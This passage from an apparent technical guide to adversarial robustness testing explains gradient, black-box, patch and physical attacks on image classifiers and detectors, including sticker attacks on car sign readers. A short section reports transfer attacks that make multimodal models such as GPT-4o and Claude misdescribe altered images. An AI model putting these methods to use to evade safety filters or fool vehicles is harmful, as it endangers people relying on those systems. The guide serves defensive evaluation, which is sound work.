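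The choice between the two types of attack also affects computing time. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets, while FAB took 12,093 seconds to cover every budget in one run. The tester can reduce PGD's time by skipping images the model already misclassified under attack at a smaller budget. The two types are also becoming less distinct. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adapted Auto-PGD to minimum-distance searches by shrinking the budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

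### Choosing steps, restarts and targets

Besides the usual forward and backward pass, each step of FAB needs a second forward pass to check whether the label has changed. The cost per image follows from the settings:

| Attack | Settings | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 2 |
| PGD | 20 steps, 3 restarts | 120 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps, 1 run | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps, 9 targets | 1,800 |
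| FAB | 100 steps, 9 targets | about 2,700 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10,000 steps, 20 values of c | 400,000 per target |

The settings for Auto-PGD and FAB come from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps, but 1,000 were usually enough to get close to the final result.

A targeted run aims at one wrong label, but any wrong label it finds counts as an error. This can help because an untargeted search tends to move towards whichever wrong label is closest at the moment, and may not find an error that way. Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD with five restarts and targeted Auto-PGD aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models, in one case 35.9% instead of 48.4%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack with restarts usually did better. Some of the targeted attack's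 advantage comes from having nine runs instead of five.

Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide 12,000 passes per image among several minimum-distance attacks, based on what worked best on 17 models. It allocated 8,700 passes to restarts and 100 to targeted runs under L-infinity, compared with 4,000 and 4,700 under L2. Neither restarts nor targeted runs are reliably better, so a careful test should include both.

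For an image classifier with ten or more labels, a reasonable start is 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, followed by 100 steps towards each of nine targets with DLR. This takes 2,000 passes per image, or two million for 1,000 images. The tester can drop each image as soon as an attack succeeds on it, so a fragile model needs far fewer passes. The tester should then run FAB and several random restarts on the remaining images. If the tester must use ordinary PGD, several step sizes are worth trying, because Croce and Hein favoured a different size for each norm in their 2019 search, with ε/10 under L-infinity, ε/4 under L2 and ε/2 under L1.

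In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra PGD steps would strengthen an attack on a CIFAR-10 network of their own design, at 8/255 with five restarts. The network's robust accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps, 77.9% after 20, 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100. The last doubling lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the stopping rule in the handgun-filter plan would have ended the search there. But accuracy fell to 70.6% when they used adversarial images prepared on a different network, which showed that the PGD results had levelled off well above the true worst case.

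## Attacks that need only the model's outputs

An attacker without a model's weights can't compute its gradients but can still search for errors by submitting inputs and studying the outputs. The three main families of black-box attack differ in the information they use.

| Family | What the attacker needs | How the search works |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A substitute model for a similar task | Attack the substitute, then submit the altered image to the target |
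| Score-based | The target's probability for each label | Estimate the gradient, or try random changes and keep the ones that help |
| Decision-based | The target's final label | Start from a misclassified image and move it closer to the original |

A tester can use these attacks to imitate an outside attacker or to check a gradient attack. When imitating an outsider, the tester should use only the access a real one would have, including any limit on queries. Checking a gradient attack requires no such limit, because the tester already has the model. For this check, Carlini and colleagues recommend running a gradient-free attack, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and a transfer attack, then comparing the results image by image. If any of these succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack probably needs fixing.

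### Building the attack on a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack on a substitute model and hopes the result also fools the target. If the target is roughly linear near the image, the effect depends on the angle between the two models' gradients. If the cosine of that angle is 0.2, an L2 step along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by a fifth as much as the best possible step of the same length. A random direction in a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target's gradient, so even a poor substitute can raise the loss much more than random noise does.

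An attacker with no suitable model can train one on the target's outputs. Papernot and colleagues did this against hosted models, and over 84% of their altered inputs fooled the target, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). Brendel, Rauber and Bethge pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that the method worked well on simple data such as handwritten digits, but that nobody had yet shown it worked on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

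Carlini and colleagues suggest that testers use a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. The undefended version of the same network is a good choice. They also advise attacking several substitutes at once and continuing until the substitute is confident in its wrong answer, which can be done in the Carlini-Wagner attack by raising κ.

The choice of substitute can greatly change the result. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked ImageNet models under L-infinity at 4/255 and measured success as the share of images whose predicted label changed. With an ordinary substitute, a transfer attack called LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one. Against Swin-L, a large robust model, switching to an adversarially trained substitute raised the success rate of another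 transfer attack, GHOST, from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered it from 49.4% to 18.0%. A tester should therefore try both kinds of substitute before concluding that attacks don't transfer.

Transfer attacks also work on commercial models that accept images and answer in text. Many of these attacks use CLIP, a public model that matches images with descriptions, as the substitute. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded against GPT-4o 13% and 16% of the time with each of two substitutes alone, and 41% of the time with both. Adding more substitutes raised the rate only to 45%. In a preliminary test on image encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and between 39% and 52% of the time on three others, so its success depends partly on how closely the target resembles CLIP.

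Newer models are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, though these are selected examples and don't show how often the attack succeeds. The attacks in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) use public CLIP models as substitutes for the targets, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They query the targets only after the altered image is finished, so limiting queries would do little to stop them.

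Success is harder to define when the output is a description. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) measures it in two ways. One asks the model a yes-or-no question and counts "no" as a success for the attack. The other asks for the main object in the picture, and a second language model judges the answer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, success rates fell as the criterion became stricter. The tester should therefore report the question and the judging rule with the success rate. Success rates are also less precise when fewer images are tested. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a success rate near 50%.

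### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can measure a slope by changing one pixel slightly and seeing how the loss responds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, use the symmetric difference

slope for pixel i ≈ [loss(x + h·eᵢ) − loss(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ changes only pixel i and h is a small number, 0.0001 in their experiments. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5. At 0.5001 the loss is 1.20003, and at 0.4999 it is 1.19997. The slope is 0.00006/0.0002, or 0.3, so brightening the pixel raises the loss.

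Those two queries provide the slope for one value only. A full gradient takes two queries for every value in the image:

| Image | Values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 1,568 | 156,800 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 6,144 | 614,400 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 301,056 | 30 million |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 536,406 | 54 million |

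An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. The step h must be at least one brightness level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, for an attacker who has to upload ordinary image files.

ZOO needs fewer queries per step because it updates only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. For large images, it first searches for a small pattern, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the image. It then concentrates on the regions where the pattern has changed most. Chen and colleagues found ZOO about as effective as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, though slower.

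Another approach changes all the pixels at once in a random direction, u. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate:

g = [loss(x + μu) − loss(x)] / μ × u

The fraction is the slope along u, and μ is the size of the trial step. A single estimate is very rough, so the attacker averages many. With 100 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the average has a cosine of about 0.18 with the true gradient if the loss is nearly linear. This is imprecise but often good enough for a step, and it takes about 100 queries instead of 6,144. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses a method of this kind, natural evolution strategies (NES), to estimate gradients for PGD.

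Estimated gradients, like exact ones, are close to zero if the model's probabilities hardly change near the image. If the model has randomness, the difference between its outputs on two queries may also be mostly noise. A cross-check on a gradient attack should therefore include a method that does not estimate gradients.

### Random search: Square Attack

Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, measure progress by the true label's lead over the best wrong label. This is the Carlini-Wagner loss with its sign reversed, so a negative lead means that the model is wrong. The L-infinity version works as follows:

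1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose one sign and set every value in the square to its original brightness plus or minus ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if the lead has fallen, and otherwise restore the previous image.
4. Repeat until the lead is negative or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

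An illustrative run on a 224 by 224 image might look like this:

| Query | Change tried | True label's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes | 2.1 | Starting point |
| 2 | Square at top left | 2.4 | Discard |
| 3 | Square in the centre | 1.3 | Keep |
| 4 | Square at the right edge | 0.4 | Keep |
| 5 | Square at the bottom | 0.9 | Discard |
| 6 | Square overlapping the centre | −0.2 | Error found |

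The first squares cover 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels here. That share halves eight times over 10,000 queries, so the last squares are only 3 by 3. Auto-PGD shortens its steps in a similar way. Every value differs from the original by the full ε, the largest change allowed, except where clipping at pure black or white reduces the difference.

The shape matters because the filters in convolutional networks are small squares. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than other shapes do. Against a ResNet-50, attacks that changed scattered pixels with independent signs needed an average of 401 queries, while attacks that changed squares with one sign per channel needed 73.

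Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The comparison below is with Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Target | Bandits: failures | Bandits: average queries | Square: failures | Square: average queries | Square: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
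| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one query means the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks on VGG-16. But these networks had no defence, and a budget of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, about three times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

Square Attack is also useful for checking white-box results. On an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes, robust accuracy under L2 at ε = 2 was 59.8% against PGD with 100 restarts, but 16.7% against one run of Square Attack. The AutoAttack set includes Square Attack alongside its gradient attacks.

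### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

When the model returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly classified image reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack, from Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image of random noise. At each step it moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original constant, then moves it slightly towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. If the model misclassifies the image after far fewer than half of the random moves, the attack shortens them.

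The changes it found were about as small as those from gradient attacks, but the search took far longer. For a ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which identified brands and celebrities, using only the top name each returned. They found adversarial examples for both, although some contained slightly visible noise.

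HopSkipJump makes better use of each label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three operations after finding a misclassified starting image:

1. Search the line between the misclassified image and the original for the boundary. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line.
2. At the boundary, try about 100 small random changes. Record +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right, multiply each change by its result, and average them. The average points roughly in the direction that leads deeper into the error region.
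3. Take a large step in that direction, halving it until the model is wrong again. Then return to the first operation.

A two-pixel image shows how an attack can find a direction from labels. Suppose that at the boundary, brightening either pixel makes the model wrong (+1) and darkening either makes it right (−1). The changes (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) then give results of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Multiplying each change by its result and averaging the products gives (0.5, 0.5), which means brightening both pixels. Away from the boundary, all four results would be the same and the average would be zero, so the attack has to find the boundary before it estimates the direction.

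The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and the best adversarial example found so far:

| Target and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any error | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any error | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, any error | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
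| ImageNet ResNet-50, any error | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still finding smaller changes after 25,000 queries.

### What a low success rate under a query limit supports

Suppose a tester had run HopSkipJump on that ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 3. The median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000, so the attack would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images at 1,000 queries and on more than half at 5,000. A low success rate at 1,000 queries is therefore evidence about this attack at that query count, but hardly any evidence about an attacker who makes more queries.

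An attacker may be able to make many queries quickly. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. Carlini and colleagues say black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. For a cross-check, the tester should keep raising the attack's query limit until the success rate levels off.

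*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded against its defence 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump 18.7% of the time, with an average of 1,923. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. The paper takes the similar rates as evidence of genuine robustness, but this conclusion is too broad. Square Attack and HopSkipJump showed no obvious advantage over the gradient attacks, but a few thousand queries may have been too few to reveal one.

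When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query limit for two attacks on an adversarially trained model, the success rate of TREMBA, which combines substitute models with queries, rose from 32.7% to 37.8%. An increase of that size would matter in most tests. They call the effect of doubling the limit negligible, which is true only of the other attack, whose success rate rose from 13.8% to 14.1%.

Their results at 4/255 also show how much the attacker's information affects the success rate:

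| Attack | Information used | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Ordinary substitute | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| SignFlip | Final label | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | Weights and gradients | 43.8% | 26.0% |

A tester who ran only Square Attack on Swin-L would have missed about two thirds of the errors AutoAttack found. But Square Attack's 8.7% is a more relevant estimate of what an outsider could do than AutoAttack's 26.0%, provided that outsiders can see the model's scores and have no better attack.

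The two rankings can also disagree. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines a robust model with an ordinary one. It had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of all, yet several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the ordinary component is the weak point, because it resembles the substitute models.

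### One change that works on many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea and found that such changes could also work on networks other than the one used to compute them.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that starts with no change and goes through a set of training images. For each image, the attack finds the smallest addition to the shared change that makes the model misclassify that image, applies it, and shrinks the total if it exceeds the budget. It repeats this until the change fools a large enough share of the set. The tester should then measure success on different images, since the change may work only on the ones used to build it.

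*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that early universal perturbations changed the predicted label of about 80% of images or more when limited to 4% of the image's norm. About 2,000 training images were enough to compute a perturbation that changed the label of 50% of images. The method is far weaker under stricter conditions. Djilani and colleagues found that, with a limit of 4/255, a universal perturbation computed on one ordinary network succeeded on 7.1% of images against another, and on about 0.2% against large robust models.

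Universal perturbations matter to security because an attacker has to compute them only once. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) builds them from CLIP and public image collections, aims them at a chosen label, and reports that they mislead image search and image generation services. If such a perturbation worked on the marketplace's handgun filter, one seller could share it with others, and a limit of 20 uploads per seller would offer little protection.

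## Patches, physical objects and other changes that are not small

A small norm budget excludes many changes that leave a picture's subject obvious, such as a ten-degree rotation. To include these, the tester has to define the permitted changes some other way.

| Change | What the tester permits | Usual search | How to check the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | Angles and offsets within fixed ranges | Try every setting on a grid | Keep the ranges narrow and the object inside the frame |
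| A few pixels | Any colour at up to k positions | Change one pixel at a time, keeping what helps | Show people the result, above all for small drawings |
| Patch | Any colours inside a region of limited size | Follow the gradient for the pixels in that region | Keep the patch off the features a person needs |
| Physical object | A printable pattern on a given surface | Follow the gradient averaged over many simulated views | Ask people to name the object in the photographs |
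| Colour, warping or weather | A range of settings for an image effect | Follow the gradient for the settings | Show people images at full strength |
| Generated image | Anything a generator produces from permitted inputs | Search over the generator's inputs | Have people label the images |

### Rotation: sampled at random or searched

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. They measured the accuracy of one ordinary network per dataset, choosing the setting in several ways:

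| How the angle and shift were chosen | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 775 settings on a grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The random setting is a noise test and the grid is an adversarial test. Both use the same network, images and permitted changes. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy is 60.9% in the noise test, but it misclassifies almost every image under at least one permitted setting.

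The errors are also unevenly spread across images. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified at a random setting, only 0.7% of images would be classified correctly in all ten independent draws. The actual figure was 20.1%, so some images must be much less likely to be misclassified than others.

The gradient search did about as well as a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and position and found many low peaks where such a search can get stuck. An exhaustive grid search is practical here because only the angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift vary. Testing five values for each shift and 31 for the angle takes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 forward passes per image. The grid can still miss an error between two of its points.

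Rotations are limited to keep the label correct, since half a turn would make a 6 into a 9. A shift can also push part of an object out of the picture. To rule this out as the cause of the drop in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view. The grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

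Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 90.9% in the noise test, which applies a random rotation and shift. Accuracy under the grid search, which looks for the worst rotation and shift, rose only to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised grid-search accuracy further, to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations did not protect against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%.

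### A few pixels, or one patch

An L0 budget limits how many values can change but not by how much. A pixel in a colour image has three values, so the tester should say whether the budget counts pixels or values.

A tester can search almost all the ways to change one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying only the eight extreme colours, with each channel fully on or fully off, gives 8,192 altered images to check. Changing two pixels gives about 34 million, and changing three gives about 91 billion. To change more than one pixel, the tester can use the gradient to pick the pixel that seems likely to raise the loss most, change it and repeat, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. Either search may miss pixels that work only in combination. Changing a few pixels rarely alters the subject of a photograph, but it can alter a handwritten digit by closing a gap in it.

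A patch attack changes pixels in only one region of the image. The tester runs a gradient attack that alters only those pixels and lets them take any valid colour. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) uses stickers covering about 5% of the image, which it describes as a common setting. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is roughly a 50 by 50 pixel square.

It is much easier to make a patch for one picture than a patch that works on many. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs seen from a simulated drone. The target network, SegFormer-B0, marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. They compared the two kinds of decal on 24 images, using only printable designs:

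| Decal | Attack success | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| A separate decal for each image | 100% | 26.2% |
| One decal for all vehicles and views | 41.7% | 3.0% |

An attacker can't reprint a decal for every video frame, so the lower figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve. A report on a patch test should include the number of images each patch had to work on.

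Any sticker also hides whatever is under it, so even a plain one may cause some errors. Testers should therefore repeat the test with an ordinary sticker of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues did this with four object detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles. Their optimised decals succeeded on 2.9% to 6.8% of images, and the control objects on 1.1% to 4.9%. For one detector the rates were 5.3% and 4.9%, so the optimised pattern added almost nothing.

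Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also used random patches as controls. An optimised patch pasted on car roofs lowered a YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random patch of the same size lowered it to 20.0%, about 72% of the fall caused by the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the losses mainly to the optimised patterns. The average drop in the detector's confidence, which was 72.6% for the optimised patch and 29.1% for the random one, supports this better than the precision results do.

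### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that fools a network in one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method. Let x be the original surface pattern, x′ the altered one, and t a random set of viewing conditions drawn from a distribution T. EOT solves

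maximise the average over t from T of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label, and the second penalises visible change. This change is measured in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two patterns and ignores the penalty. The table gives the probability of the target label in three views:

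| Pattern | From the front | Turned 30 degrees | In dim light | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.60 |

Pattern A would be the better choice for the front view alone, but EOT selects B because the logarithm heavily penalises views in which a pattern almost never works.

For a three-dimensional object, each step of the search goes as follows:

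1. Draw a batch of random conditions, such as distance, rotation, lighting, background, camera noise and errors in the printed colours.
2. Render the object with the current pattern under each condition.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective for each rendering, trace it back to the pattern, and average the results.
4. Change the pattern in that direction, keep its colours within the valid range, and repeat with new conditions.

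The third step is possible because each pixel in a simple rendering is a constant plus a weighted sum of points on the pattern. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one batch to the next.

The tester must then measure success on views that the search did not use. Athalye and colleagues made 200 patterns for ten simulated objects and tested each from 100 new viewpoints. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 83.4% of the views. EOT maximises an average, so a pattern with a high score can still fail from particular angles. Making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change.

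The simulated conditions have to include the limits of printing and the camera. Shrestha and colleagues used a decal two metres wide, with a pattern 256 points across. From a height at which each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, the decal spans only about 36 pixels, so the camera can't record the pattern's finest detail. They therefore blurred the pattern during the search.

They also printed and scanned 216 colours to learn which ones their printer could reproduce. Limiting the search to those colours, instead of a generic set, raised the attack's average success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% against one network and lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% against another.

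Woo and Lee tested whether adding simulated rain, fog and other weather to the search improved their patches. They conclude that it did not, because the weather-trained patches reduced the detector's confidence less in all six comparisons. But those patches also lowered mean average precision more in all six, so whether the simulated weather helped depends on which measure matters to the user.

### Early printed objects and road signs

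Athalye and colleagues had two of their patterns made as full-colour 3D prints. They chose the target labels at random and took 100 photographs of each object from various viewpoints:

| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly identified the unaltered prints every time. The experiment showed that such objects can exist, but two objects are too few to estimate how often the method would work on others.

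In the same year, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* described an attack that used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the altered sign the attackers' chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving vehicle.

A classifier of this kind only has to name a sign, while a detector also has to find it in the scene. A reply from later in 2017 stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

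### Tests on commercial cars and recent detectors

The broadest of these tests on commercial cars found that most sign attacks failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published sticker attacks, meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' own networks, so they prepared each attack on two substitute networks. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign.

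Wang and colleagues drove each combination three times, in sunshine on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. In 28 combinations the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved the same car, the stickers hid the stop sign on all three runs. The attacks' success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the code was not public. But on the substitute models, two of the three rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals had, and the third did better.

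They suggest that memory is one reason for the failures. In a separate test, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. Against such a car, a sticker has to hide the sign throughout the approach. If it works 90% of the time on each of ten independent stretches of road, it succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time. But memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of working on each stretch has a 65% chance of working at least once.

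But memory can't fully explain the results. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks, and the car that the stickers fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitutes may matter more.

For drones and aircraft, the recent evidence is thinner. Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. The scale of the models made the pictures equivalent to views from about 12 to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs within the range of heights they had simulated, the decal never succeeded. With no successes in 21 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

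1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

The success rate in simulation was only 12.1%, so we can't conclude from this experiment that printing weakened the attack. The photographs also came from only seven poses, so they are less informative than 21 independent trials. The one success came from a closer view, outside the simulated range.

In simulation, the decal's success rate depended strongly on distance and angle. Against SegFormer-B0, in views from almost directly above, it was 69.1% at 19–30 metres and 3.6% at 50–63 metres. Across all heights, it was 28.9% within ten degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. A physical test should report results for each condition, because an average depends on how many photographs the tester took from each position.

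The patch design that works better in simulation can also work worse when printed. In Woo and Lee's simulated tests, patches laid around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for patches on its roof. In the printed results, which they credit to an earlier study, the roof patches worked better. On a side street, the detector kept 20% to 34% of its usual confidence with a patch on the roof, and 43% or 75% with patches around the car.

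Some physical tests are too small to support a success rate. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports results for a printed patch on bottles in four conditions. The YOLOv5 detector labelled the original bottle as a chair and as a television monitor. On two new bottles it gave the right label, once with 81% confidence, but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

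For a driving system, the tester also needs to know whether a detection error changes what the vehicle does. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) sets up this kind of test for systems built on vision-language models, using CARLA, a simulator in which each driving decision affects what the camera sees next.

### Colour, weather and generated images

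An attack can also search over the settings of an image effect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents several attacks of this type for ImageNet. The fog attack uses the gradient to adjust the numbers that determine where a standard graphics program draws fog. The snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. The Elastic attack moves neighbouring pixels short distances together, so that the picture bends smoothly.

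In Kang and colleagues' examples, random snow had little effect on the classifier, while lighter snow placed by an adversarial search caused confident errors. ImageNet-C also includes fog and snow, but generates them at random. To keep the labels correct, Kang and colleagues capped each attack's strength at or below the point where the images start to confuse people.

A colour attack works similarly, but it searches for a rule that changes one colour into another, within a limit on how far any colour may move. People should check the results when colour helps define the label, as it does for ripe and unripe fruit.

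Attackers can make larger changes to what an image shows by using a generative model, which produces images from a list of input numbers. The attacker follows the classifier's gradient back through the generator and adjusts the input numbers, which might alter a face's hair or expression. Kang and colleagues found one early attack of this kind weak and suited only to simple images, and another subject to the instability of the generator it used.

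No distance limit guarantees that a generated image keeps its label, so the tester should have several people label the images without seeing the classifier's answer. The tester should exclude any image whose intended label they don't agree on. If an attack has 100 reported successes and the labellers reject 20, only 80 count.

### Attacks absent from training

A defence can do well against the attacks its developers trained on and badly against others. Kang and colleagues proposed a score for this, which OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) calls Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For an attack A at six strengths,

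UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

The sum in the denominator comes from networks of a fixed design, adversarially trained on A. Suppose a model's accuracies at the six strengths are 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0%, which add up to 240. If the adversarially trained networks score 85, 80, 75, 65, 55 and 40%, their total is 400, so the model's UAR is 100 × 240/400 = 60. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as networks trained for the attack, and those networks may still make many errors.

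mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, fog, snow, a striped noise pattern called Gabor, and changes to the compressed data in a JPEG file. Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on any of the six, because mUAR would no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories. The budgets below are in brightness levels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR under L-infinity | mUAR |
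|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
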